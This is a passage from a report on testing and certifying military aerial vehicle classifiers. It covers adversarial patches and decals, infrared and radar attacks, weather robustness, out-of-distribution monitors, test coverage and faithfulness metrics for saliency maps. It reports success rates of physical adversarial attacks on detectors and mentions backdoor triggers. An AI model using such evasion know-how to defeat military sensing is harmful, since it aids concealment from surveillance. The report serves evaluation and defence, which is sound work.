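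Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated. But a failed field attack has the same weakness as a failed digital one, since a better attacker might succeed, and in another trial the patterns did work. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed real cars from above, with patterns on the roof or on the ground around the car. They measured the fall in the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that there is an object in the box at all:

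| Scene and position of the pattern | Fall in score, digital test | Fall in score, filmed cars |
|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25–79% |

The two columns use slightly different formulas, so small differences between them mean little. But the digital test ranked the patterns in the wrong order for the street, where the pattern around the car did better in the digital test and worse in the field. Results also varied a lot between cars. In the car park, the score fell by 79% for a blue car in the shade and by 25% for a white car in the sun.

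A car can still be detected when its score drops. If a detector reports everything above 0.5, it still reports a car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Du and colleagues therefore also calculate, at a range of thresholds, how often the detector finds each car with the pattern relative to how often it finds the same car without it.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports similar digital tests. Its field figures come from Du and colleagues, so the two papers together report only one field trial. The digital results show why an attack test needs a control. An optimised pattern on the roof cut mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20.0%. By that measure, about 36 of the 50 points lost came from simply covering the roof. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns. The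 objectness scores support that explanation better than mAP does, since they fell by 73% with the optimised pattern and 29% with the random one.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) subtracts the success rate of a control, an unoptimised decal of the same size, from that of the adversarial decal. Against one detector, the adversarial decal succeeded in 5.3% of simulated attempts and the control in 4.9%, a net rate of 0.4 percentage points. A certifying body needs both the raw and net rates, because the first shows how often the model misses the vehicle and the second shows how much of that depends on an enemy who knows machine learning.

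Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attempts within that range succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (at 95% confidence), which is above the 12.1% found in simulation. Because the 21 attempts came from only seven poses, the real upper bound is probably even higher. The researchers say the trial can't distinguish a decal that never works from one that works as often as in simulation.

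Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap camouflage and decoys already exist, and that an adversarial pattern is most interesting if it works better than they do. Field tests should therefore include ordinary camouflage and decoys. For decoys, testers can count how many the model labels as real vehicles and how many human analysts do. If the model accepts 30 of 40 inflatable tanks and analysts accept 28, the decoys are convincing. If analysts accept only 5, the model has a problem that its accuracy on real vehicles wouldn't reveal.

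Testers also have to choose what counts as one attempt, such as a single video frame or a whole drone pass. A camera running at 25 frames per second records 250 frames of a truck in ten seconds. If an enemy hides the truck in 90% of them, the system may still detect it in enough of the other 25 to raise an alert. The share of passes on which the system misses the truck is therefore usually more informative than the share of frames.

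### Infrared and radar

Most of the infrared evidence comes from close range. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that patterns worn by pedestrians evaded an infrared person detector in 92.6% of physical trials. The rate was 100% at 4.8 to 6.0 metres and still above 85% at 8.4 metres. The attack weakened as the pedestrian became smaller in the image, and a surveillance drone would normally be much further away. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) similarly found that specially made clothing lost much of its effect at long range or when it was partly blocked from view.

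Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects, and it works at night and through smoke. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) report in *SAIPAS* that attacks on SAR recognition exist only in simulation. Their simulated attack, which adds radar reflectors to the scene, fooled one target-recognition model 69.1% of the time, even though the attacker didn't know the radar's viewing direction. They also note that a small change to the pixels, as measured by a norm, can still produce an image that violates the physics of radar, so a digital attack may test the model on images that no radar could produce.

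Adversarial attacks that resemble electronic jamming have also not been publicly tested in the field. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes one such attack, which has "strong potential for physical realization". Nobody has publicly measured the gap between simulation and field results for radar, so a certifying body can't assume that it resembles the gap for printed patterns.

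### How performance falls as conditions worsen

Bad weather can seriously reduce a detector's accuracy even without an attack. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light cut the detector's mAP from 56.2% to 34.2% on images with no pattern. The National Academies add slower causes of lost accuracy, such as dirt on a sensor, changing landscapes and updates to the sensor's software.

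MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to Pentagon evaluators, asks for "graceful degradation", meaning that performance should decline gradually as inputs become less like the training data. To measure this, testers apply a corruption such as fog to the same images at increasing severity and record the accuracy at each level. Suppose that the invented vehicle classifier, which scores 95% on clear images, scores 93%, 85% and 62% in light, moderate and heavy fog. Its drops are 2, 10 and 33 points, an average of 15. A rival that scores 95% on clear images and 80% in all three kinds of fog has the same average drop. The first model is more accurate in light and moderate fog but dangerously inaccurate in heavy fog, so the certifying body needs the accuracy at each severity level as well as the average. It also needs severity in physical units, such as visibility in metres, because suppliers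 may define their levels differently.

Testers can simulate sensor failure by degrading or switching off one sensor at a time. If a system with a camera and an infrared sensor scores 95% with both, 92% with the camera alone and 58% with infrared alone, it has very little backup when the camera fails or an enemy dazzles it.

An average over conditions can be just as misleading as an average over severities. The classifier's 950 correct labels on 1,000 images might break down like this:

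| Condition | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Overcast | 250 | 242 | 97% |
| Dusk, no snow | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Dusk with snow | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Worst-condition accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy in any single condition, here 60%. If a unit takes the model on a winter mission where 40% of the images show snow at dusk and the other three conditions supply 20% each, overall accuracy falls to about 81%. Worst-condition accuracy is unreliable when a condition has few images. The last row has only 50, so the 60% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. If testers split the data into hundreds of tiny groups, one of them will score very low by chance.

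An attack's overall success rate can be much lower than its success rate under particular conditions. A decal designed by Shrestha and colleagues succeeded in 12.7% of simulated attempts against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal succeeded in 69.1% of attempts from 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. The model would meet a requirement that attacks succeed less than 15% of the time overall, but a low-flying drone using it would miss most of the vehicles carrying the decal that it flew over.

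### Inputs outside the operating domain

No test set contains every kind of input a model will receive, so a system also needs a way to detect when an input is too unfamiliar for the model's output to be trusted. The National Academies say that current models "do not know what they do not know". Engineers usually add a monitor that scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold.

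Two rates describe a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs: the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags and the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of unfamiliar images and 5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, it flags 70 unfamiliar images and 495 ordinary ones. Only about one flag in eight is correct, and the monitor misses 30 unfamiliar images. Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUROC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random ordinary one. The AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but an operator can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

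A monitor's measured detection rate depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the testers pick. A monitor for aerial pictures will easily flag a photograph of a kitchen, but a vehicle type missing from the training data, parked on familiar sand, is much harder to detect and more likely to occur. Testers should report detection rates separately for each kind of unfamiliar input, and check how often the model is wrong on images the monitor does not flag.

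### Whether the tests cover enough conditions

A larger training set doesn't necessarily cover a broader range of images. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech, describes two sets of satellite images for detecting aircraft, one with 21,151 images and the other with 10,849. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy when tested on the smaller one, while a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger.

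The explanation seems to be the combinations of conditions in each dataset. The larger set came from southern California and the smaller from the north. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images contained 98% of the combinations found in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88% of those found in the north. The model trained on southern images was therefore tested on more combinations that were missing from its training data. Two datasets can't establish a rule, but testers can get a warning with little effort by calculating this overlap before anyone runs the model.

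Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of conditions that a dataset contains. If testers add four altitude bands, three viewing angles and three sensor states (clean, dirty and noisy) to the earlier 24 combinations of lighting, terrain and season, the total rises to 24 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 864. Many of these combinations will be hard to photograph.

Testers can settle for testing pairs of conditions, such as "dusk and snow" or "dirty lens and high altitude". Multiplying the number of options for each pair of factors and adding up the results gives 149 pairs of values. A test set that contains 134 of them has a pairwise coverage of 134 ÷ 149, or 90%. Since one image covers 15 pairs, full coverage takes relatively few images. It takes at least 16, because lighting and altitude alone make 16 pairs and each image can show only one of them.

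*TestifAI* (2026) points out that this shortcut assumes most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. If the classifier fails only in snow, at dusk and from high altitude, a test set that covers every pair of conditions could miss the failure. One image per pair is also too few to measure accuracy for that pair. A pilot study in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that uneven numbers of examples could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data might not undo the effect.

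Testers also have to choose the right factors to vary. In an experiment on satellite images of aircraft, Lanus, Lee and Freeman left certain conditions out of the training data. Gaps in climate zone, time of day and image resolution had a detectable effect on precision and recall, but gaps in the camera's viewing angle did not. The decals' success rate, however, fell from 28.9% when viewed from almost directly overhead to zero at steep slants. A list of factors chosen to test natural robustness may therefore be wrong for testing attacks.

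High coverage is evidence that a test is thorough, but the model can still fail it. Some researchers instead measure coverage inside the network by counting how many neurons the test inputs activate, but *M³-Test* (2026) cites evidence that raising this count may not reveal more real defects. Combinations of outside conditions are easier to interpret and don't require access to the model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used such combinations to pick sets of handwritten digits that stress a model, an approach meant for testers who have no rights to the model.

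Coverage can also help after certification. Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and an upcoming Arctic mission. If the training data cover enough of the Arctic conditions, the unit uses the model. If another model has better coverage, it uses that one. If there are particular gaps in the coverage, the software alerts a person whenever the system operates in them, and the developers collect data to fill them.

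### Why developers shouldn't see the test

A test set stops being a fair test once developers have used it to improve the model, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions, each truly 95% accurate, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score a little over 96% by luck, and the supplier will report that score.

The American manual requires an independent test dataset for this reason. MIT Lincoln Laboratory goes further and advises evaluators to make a new test set for each evaluation if the developer, even a trusted one, has ever received the old set. It adds that a programme that scores models on a known test set may select a model that has memorised it.

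Secret test images can still inflate a model's score if they are near-copies of the training images. If testers split a drone's video at random, frames a fraction of a second apart end up in both the training and test sets, so the model may be tested on a truck it has effectively already seen. Assigning each flight entirely to one set prevents this. Withholding whole regions or vehicle types from training is stricter, and closer to what will happen when the unit moves.

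### Simulated images and missing enemy vehicles

Testers rarely have enough pictures of enemy equipment. Lemeire and colleagues attribute the shortage of labelled SAR images to the cost of collecting them and the secrecy of many operational datasets. Developers' test data are also often proprietary, so the Defense Department can't see them, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024), which the Pentagon's operational test office supported. Hartnett and colleagues found no public model or labelled dataset well suited to their desert site. A standard detector with no training on overhead images had an mAP of 0.00 on theirs.

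Simulation can fill some of the gaps because it lets testers place any vehicle in any weather and repeat a scene with one thing changed, which is nearly impossible outdoors. Seif and colleagues propose treating simulations, laboratory tests and field trials as one body of evidence, with a record of how realistic each one is. This requires measuring how much results differ between the three.

The simplest way to measure the gap between simulated and real performance is to build simulated copies of real scenes and run the model on both. If the classifier scores 94% on simulated images of friendly trucks and 81% on matching photographs, the gap is 13 points. Testers might then expect a score of 92% on simulated enemy trucks to mean about 79% in the field. This assumes that the gap is the same for enemy trucks, which testers can't check without photographs of them. The gap may differ because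 the simulation may get the enemy trucks' paint, wear and heat wrong.

Simulation may be unreliable even for choosing between two models. A constant gap would preserve their ranking, but in the trial with cars in the street, the pattern that won in digital tests lost in the field. It is safer to use simulation to find failures, which testers can then try to reproduce outdoors, than to show that there are none.

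### Whether natural and adversarial robustness predict each other

Much less testing would be needed if a model that copes with fog also coped with attacks. Robustness to attacks logically guarantees robustness to sensor noise in one narrow case. A model that withstands every change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel also withstands sensor noise that stays within 8 levels. This guarantee doesn't cover fog and snow, which change many pixels by far more.

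Robustness to random noise is only weak evidence of robustness to attack, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. Randomised smoothing uses a model's behaviour under random noise to guarantee robustness to attack, but only for changes that are small in ℓ2 norm. Painting a roof changes the image by much more than that.

There is little direct evidence on whether aerial models that handle bad weather well also resist attacks, because none of the aerial studies above scored many models on both and compared the rankings. Woo and Lee combined weather and an attack, but on only one detector. Simulated weather slightly weakened the roof pattern, whose effect on the objectness score fell from 73% to 64%. The detector still had an mAP of only 7.1% with both the pattern and the weather, compared with 34.2% in the weather alone.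 So a certifying body can't use a good fog score in place of an attack test, or the reverse. It should also ask for some tests that combine them, because an enemy can choose to attack in fog.

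## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Robustness tests show how often the hypothetical classifier fails, but not which parts of an image it relies on. An explanation should identify those parts, but it can do so only if it is faithful to what the model computed. Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that anyone who knew what was important to a model wouldn't need to estimate it.

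Suppose a saliency map highlights the bare earth beside a tank. The classifier may be using the earth, or it may be using the tank while the map is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) write in *Unifying VXAI* that people can't confidently tell these cases apart by looking.

Evaluators sometimes compare the map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box, and the score is hits ÷ (hits + misses). *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) objects that a model may recognise a car partly by the road, so an accurate map of that model would lose points for highlighting the road. On the military classifier, a map that failed to show a reliance on bare earth would score higher in the pointing game than one that showed it.

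Evaluators can test an explanation method by planting a cue in the training data. For example, they could train a copy of the classifier on images in which only a small painted marker distinguishes tanks from tractors, then check whether the method's maps highlight the marker. This shows whether the method works on the copy. Evaluators don't know which cues the model that the unit will use relies on, so they have to score the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly.

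### Removing the highlighted parts

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests. In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by their importance on the map and replaces them with a constant value, starting with the most important. As it goes, it records the model's probability for the original label. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop quickly. With *x*(*t*) for the image after the program has removed the top fraction *t* of its pixels, and *f* for the model's score, the result is the area under the curve:

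deletion score = ∫₀¹ *f*(*x*(*t*)) d*t*.

A low score is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels, most important first, so a high score is good.

A toy model shows how much the test depends on what "removing" a feature means. Its score is 3*a* + 2*b* + 0*c*, and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the score starts at 5. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, then removing *a*, *b* and *c* in that order gives scores of 5, 2, 0 and 0. The order *c*, *b*, *a* gives 5, 5, 3 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the areas under the curves are 1.5 and 3.5, so the test correctly rates the ranking that puts *a* first as better.

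Now suppose that *a* is usually 1, that *b* and *c* are usually 0, and that removing a feature means setting it to its usual value. Both orders then give 5, 5, 3 and 3, so the test doesn't distinguish the right ranking from the reverse, even though the model hasn't changed. A similar problem arises when a program removes patches of an aerial image by filling them with average grey. This barely alters a grey truck on a grey road, however much the truck contributes to the label.

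No way of removing pixels is neutral. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use constant values rather than blurring, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they use a blurred background, because the classifier might label an oval region restored onto a blank one as a balloon.

In the deletion test, the probability may also fall because an image with blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, not because the evidence has gone. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) recounts an example in which hiding about 4% of an image's pixels overturned its label. Such a drop may occur because the map found the decisive evidence or because the model is brittle. Evaluators can get some idea of which by removing the same number of pixels at random and comparing the two curves.

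The two tests often favour different explanation methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these scores on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | How it works | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | hides random parts of the image and records the scores | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | fits a simple formula to the scores of altered copies | 0.34 | 0.051 |
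| SmoothGrad | averages the saliency maps of noisy copies | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| DeepLIFT | traces the difference from a reference image back through the network | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE has the best insertion score in the table and the second-worst deletion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the shape of the maps, since spread-out maps do well on insertion and sharply focused ones on deletion. It recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original, but the method it introduces also dominates the deletion benchmark. A supplier could likewise favor the test that suits its own method, so a certifying body shouldn't let suppliers choose the test.

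### Checking the numbers as well as the ranking

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity measures how well an attribution's numbers predict what happens when the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity = the average over *I* of [*I*·Φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*))]².

Here *I* lists the amount that the evaluator subtracts from each feature, and Φ (phi) lists the number that the explanation gives each feature. Multiplying each amount by its feature's number and adding up the results gives *I*·Φ, the fall in score that the explanation predicts. The expression in round brackets is the actual fall. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

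For the toy model, take three explanations and two ways of choosing *I*:

| Numbers for *a*, *b*, *c* | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing all three at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 12.67 | 0 |

The last explanation gives all the credit to a feature that the model ignores. It still gets a perfect score when the evaluator removes every feature at once, because its numbers add up to 5, the correct total.

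Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of perturbation *I* determines which explanation method scores best. If *I* makes very small changes to single features, the best possible explanation is the gradient. If it removes one whole feature at a time, the best is occlusion. If it removes random subsets of features drawn from a particular distribution, the best is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. A supplier who is free to choose *I* can therefore make its own method look best.

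For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches rather than scattered pixels. They argue that when scattered pixels are removed, the neighbouring pixels still contain most of the information. A tester of the vehicle classifier could use patches about the size of a turret or a wheel, the parts an analyst would want to know about.

Infidelity also has no natural scale. If a developer multiplies all the model's scores by 10 and the explanation's numbers grow to match, infidelity rises a hundredfold although the explanation is just as good. A pass mark such as 0.5 would mean nothing unless the requirement also fixed the scale of the model's scores.

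### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed a test to separate lost information from strange-looking images. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and it works as follows:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
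4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

For each pixel *i*, the altered image is

*x̃*ᵢ = (1 − *m*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ + *m*ᵢμ,

where *m*ᵢ is 1 for a removed pixel and 0 for the rest, and μ is the average colour. Because the new model has seen blanked-out pixels throughout its training, they no longer surprise it. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels probably held information that the original model used.

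Retraining greatly changes the result of a deletion test. A standard network had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, which fell to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of every image's pixels. A network that they retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop had therefore come from the unfamiliar look of the images, and a deletion test without retraining would have counted it as lost evidence.

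They then applied ROAR to 18 explanation methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge filter, which doesn't use the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two related methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. VarGrad measures how much the maps of the noisy copies vary, and SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them.

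"Worse than random" may overstate how bad these popular methods are, though the results are still a serious warning about them. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map picked out a tank's outline precisely, removing those pixels would leave a tank-shaped hole that the retrained model could learn to recognise, whereas removing pixels by a random ranking would not.

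Redundant cues cause a different problem. If either the barrel or the tracks are enough to identify a tank, removing the barrel may leave accuracy unchanged even though the original model used the barrel. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop once the last redundant feature is gone. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists later variants of the test, including Eval-X, which trains a stand-in model on images with a random half of their pixels masked.

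The main limitation of ROAR for certification is that it measures retrained networks rather than the model the unit will use. It can help an authority decide which explanation methods to accept for aerial images in general, but it can't show whether the saliency map on an operator's screen is right.

### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals at each stage.

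One of their measures of similarity is the rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of pixels or patches and *d* is the change in each one's rank. Suppose that a map ranks four patches 1, 2, 3, 4. If randomising the weights leaves the ranks unchanged, ρ is 1, and the method has failed. If the new ranks are 3, 1, 4, 2, the squared changes add up to 10 and ρ is 0, so the new ranking bears no relation to the old one.

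Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any model. An analyst who saw a crisp outline of a tank might take it as proof that the classifier had recognised the tank, even though a network with random weights would have produced nearly the same picture.

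Maps from integrated gradients still looked like the original object after several layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs had changed, so patches that had counted for the label could now count against it. Rank correlation fell to about zero when it included the signs and stayed high when it ignored them. A requirement to pass this test therefore has to name the similarity measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from a newer kind of network also seemed more alike under one correlation measure than under another.

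Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned something about digits.

Failing the weights test isn't always conclusive, because the result depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, as it highlighted the right object. In ordinary photographs with one central object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object and so produce similar maps. Testers of a vehicle classifier could use scenes with a tank and a tractor side by side. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object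 Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to detectors, which routinely handle scenes with several objects.

Passing the weights test is even weaker evidence. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless speckles would pass, because changing the weights would change the speckles. Plain gradients passed the weights test but did worse than random under ROAR. Guided backpropagation failed the weights test, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, when built on top of it, did best under ROAR on photographs of birds. An authority that required only one of these tests could approve software that would fail the other.

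### The question-answering score in the European proposal

The TAID Working Group takes its explainability metric from *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021). The metric, called the degree of explainability (DoX), measures how well a body of text can answer basic questions.

An evaluator first lists the aspects that need explaining, such as "the risk of heart disease". Software then does the rest:

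1. It splits the explanatory text into short statements.
2. It combines each aspect with basic question words, such as why, how, what and when.
3. A language model turns every question and statement into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists measures how relevant the statement is to the question.
4. The software discards near-duplicates and statements with a relevance below 0.15, and adds up the rest for each question.
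5. It averages these totals over all the aspects and question words.

With *P*(*a*, *q*) for the total relevance of the statements about aspect *a* to question word *q*, the score is

average DoX = Σ*P*(*a*, *q*) ÷ (number of aspects × number of question words).

With two aspects and two question words, totals of 1.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5. The score has no maximum, because every additional relevant statement raises the total.

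Sovrano and Vitali tested the score on a program that approves loans and one that predicts heart disease. Adding the output of an explanation method to what each program displayed roughly tripled the score, from 0.46 to 1.52 for loans and from 0.53 to 1.49 for heart disease. They also used two studies, with 103 and 89 participants, that compared this basic display with explanations drawing on more than 50 extra web pages. The score rose from 1.19 to 18.75 for loans and from 0.21 to 21.59 for heart disease, and participants with the extra material did better on a quiz.

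That is rather weak support. The improvement was on questions that people couldn't answer from the basic display, so those who had the extra pages were almost bound to do better. Many of the questions also weren't about the model. One was about the kind of chest pain people feel with angina, which anyone could look up on a medical website without knowing how the program made its prediction.

The main limitation, which Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge, is that the score assumes the information is correct, so a false reason for a label can score as well as the true one. They advise using it alongside metrics that check correctness. The score also can't be applied directly to a black-box model, and a supplier could raise it by attaching a long manual. The metric is a reasonable way to check whether documentation covers the topics operators need, but it is more a measure of documentation than of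 explainability.

### What the catalogue of metrics contains

Dembinsky and colleagues have made the fullest inventory of automatic metrics for explanations. They screened 866 papers in full, kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Of these, 18 groups directly measure fidelity, their term for faithfulness. Others measure such things as brevity, computing time and agreement with human expectations. The groups closest to the tests described here are:

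| Kind of metric | What the evaluator needs to change or prepare | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| comparison with known or human-marked answers | special data | 119 |
| removing features in the order the explanation gives | the input | 75 |
| changing features without following that order | the input | 10 |
| retraining after removal | the model | 10 |
| randomising the weights | the model | 5 |
| randomising the labels | the model | 2 |

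The most common approach, comparing an explanation with marked answers, often measures whether the explanation looks right to people. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that when human annotators mark the answers, a trivial map that always highlights the centre of the image can score well. The number of papers that proposed each kind of metric is a poor guide to which one to trust.

Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. The review doesn't compare the metrics experimentally, and how often they agree in practice is an open question. Only two of the 41 groups have a record of use on explanations written in ordinary language, so the written reasons of language models are largely uncovered. Because thresholds are scarce, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several different metrics and comparing each explanation with a random one. They also suggest that if a simple model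 that people can read directly performs as well as the black box, a developer may do better to use it and avoid the problem. That could work for predicting when a part will fail from a dozen sensor readings, but is much less likely to work for recognising vehicles in photographs.

### When explanation methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. A simple measure of agreement between two methods is the fraction of top features they share. If LIME and SHAP each list five patches of a tank image and have two in common, their agreement is 40%.

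Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right. In the toy model, the gradient gives *a*, *b* and *c* values of 3, 2 and 0. SHAP compares each feature with its usual value. If *a* is always 1, SHAP gives *a* a value of 3 × (1 − 1) = 0, while *b*, which is usually 0 but is 1 here, gets 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. The gradient shows what would happen if *a* changed, and SHAP shows what made this input's score differ from the average. The difference matters when a unit moves to new terrain. If every training image shows bare earth, SHAP may assign the earth a value of zero, even though the classifier would fail on snow.

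Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that an explanation should count as robust only if several methods with the same goal agree on it. The core condition is

*d*(*X*(*z*), φ(*X̂*(*z*))) < ε,

where *z* is an input with its output, *X* and *X̂* are the explanations from two methods, φ converts one into the other's format, and *d* measures how far apart they are. The tolerance ε has nothing to do with an attacker's budget here, and evaluators have to set it for each use. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, since otherwise two methods that always highlighted the centre of the image would agree perfectly.

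Before comparing explanation methods, evaluators should check that each one gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Guided backpropagation fails the second requirement when it produces the same saliency map for a trained network and one with random weights.

The proposal is conceptual, with no new experiments. Schuster and Boge say that failures of their criteria have exposed bad explanations, but that nobody yet knows how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness. Agreement between explanation methods is convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. LIME and RISE both hide parts of the image, so a classifier that reacts oddly to hidden patches could distort both explanations in the same way. Developers can also train for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how to adjust the amount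 of disagreement between methods during training. The resulting model may really be easier to explain, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence, even if nobody intends to deceive. For certification, disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate an explanation, but agreement is not enough to approve it.

### What attributions can't show

Some limits are mathematical, so better software won't remove them. Take two toy models that see only the brightness of a vehicle's roof, which is equally often dark, medium or bright:

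| Roof | Model A's score for "military" | Model B's score for "military" |
|---|---|---|
| dark | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| medium | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| bright | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Models A and B both have an average score of 0.5, and both score a vehicle with a medium-bright roof at 0.6. Any method whose numbers must add up to the difference from the average, as SHAP's do, has to assign brightness +0.1 for both models, because brightness is the only feature. But if the enemy paints the roof white, model A's score for "military" rises while model B's drops to zero, and nobody can tell from the +0.1 which will happen.

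Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves, such as whether it relies on a misleading cue. These methods may still work on some models, but an evaluator can't assume they do without further knowledge of the model.

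Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a specific question, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better than a complex attribution method. Testers could check whether the vehicle classifier relies on bare earth by replacing the ground with grass in the images of the 495 military vehicles it labels correctly. If 124 lose the label "military", the ground matters for about 25% of them. The editing itself might change some labels, so testers should also replace the earth with different earth. If only 10 labels change in that second test, editing probably explains only a small part of the effect. A certifying body can set a pass mark for this test much more easily than for infidelity, but testers have to suspect a cue before they can test for it.

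### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability could help find cues that nobody suspected. Researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a network compute and how they combine to produce an output. They can test an explanation by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If evaluators found a part of the vehicle classifier that responded to bare earth and raised the "military" score, they could predict errors in snow before anyone collected snowy images. They might also find a part that responds to a backdoor's trigger, which would probably not appear in any test image.

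*Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed account of how an image classifier detects cars. One unit combines evidence of windows towards the top with evidence of wheels towards the bottom, much as a person might describe a car. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. An evaluator who understood the car unit would still have to separate the car information from the dog information in those units before knowing what the network does with a car.

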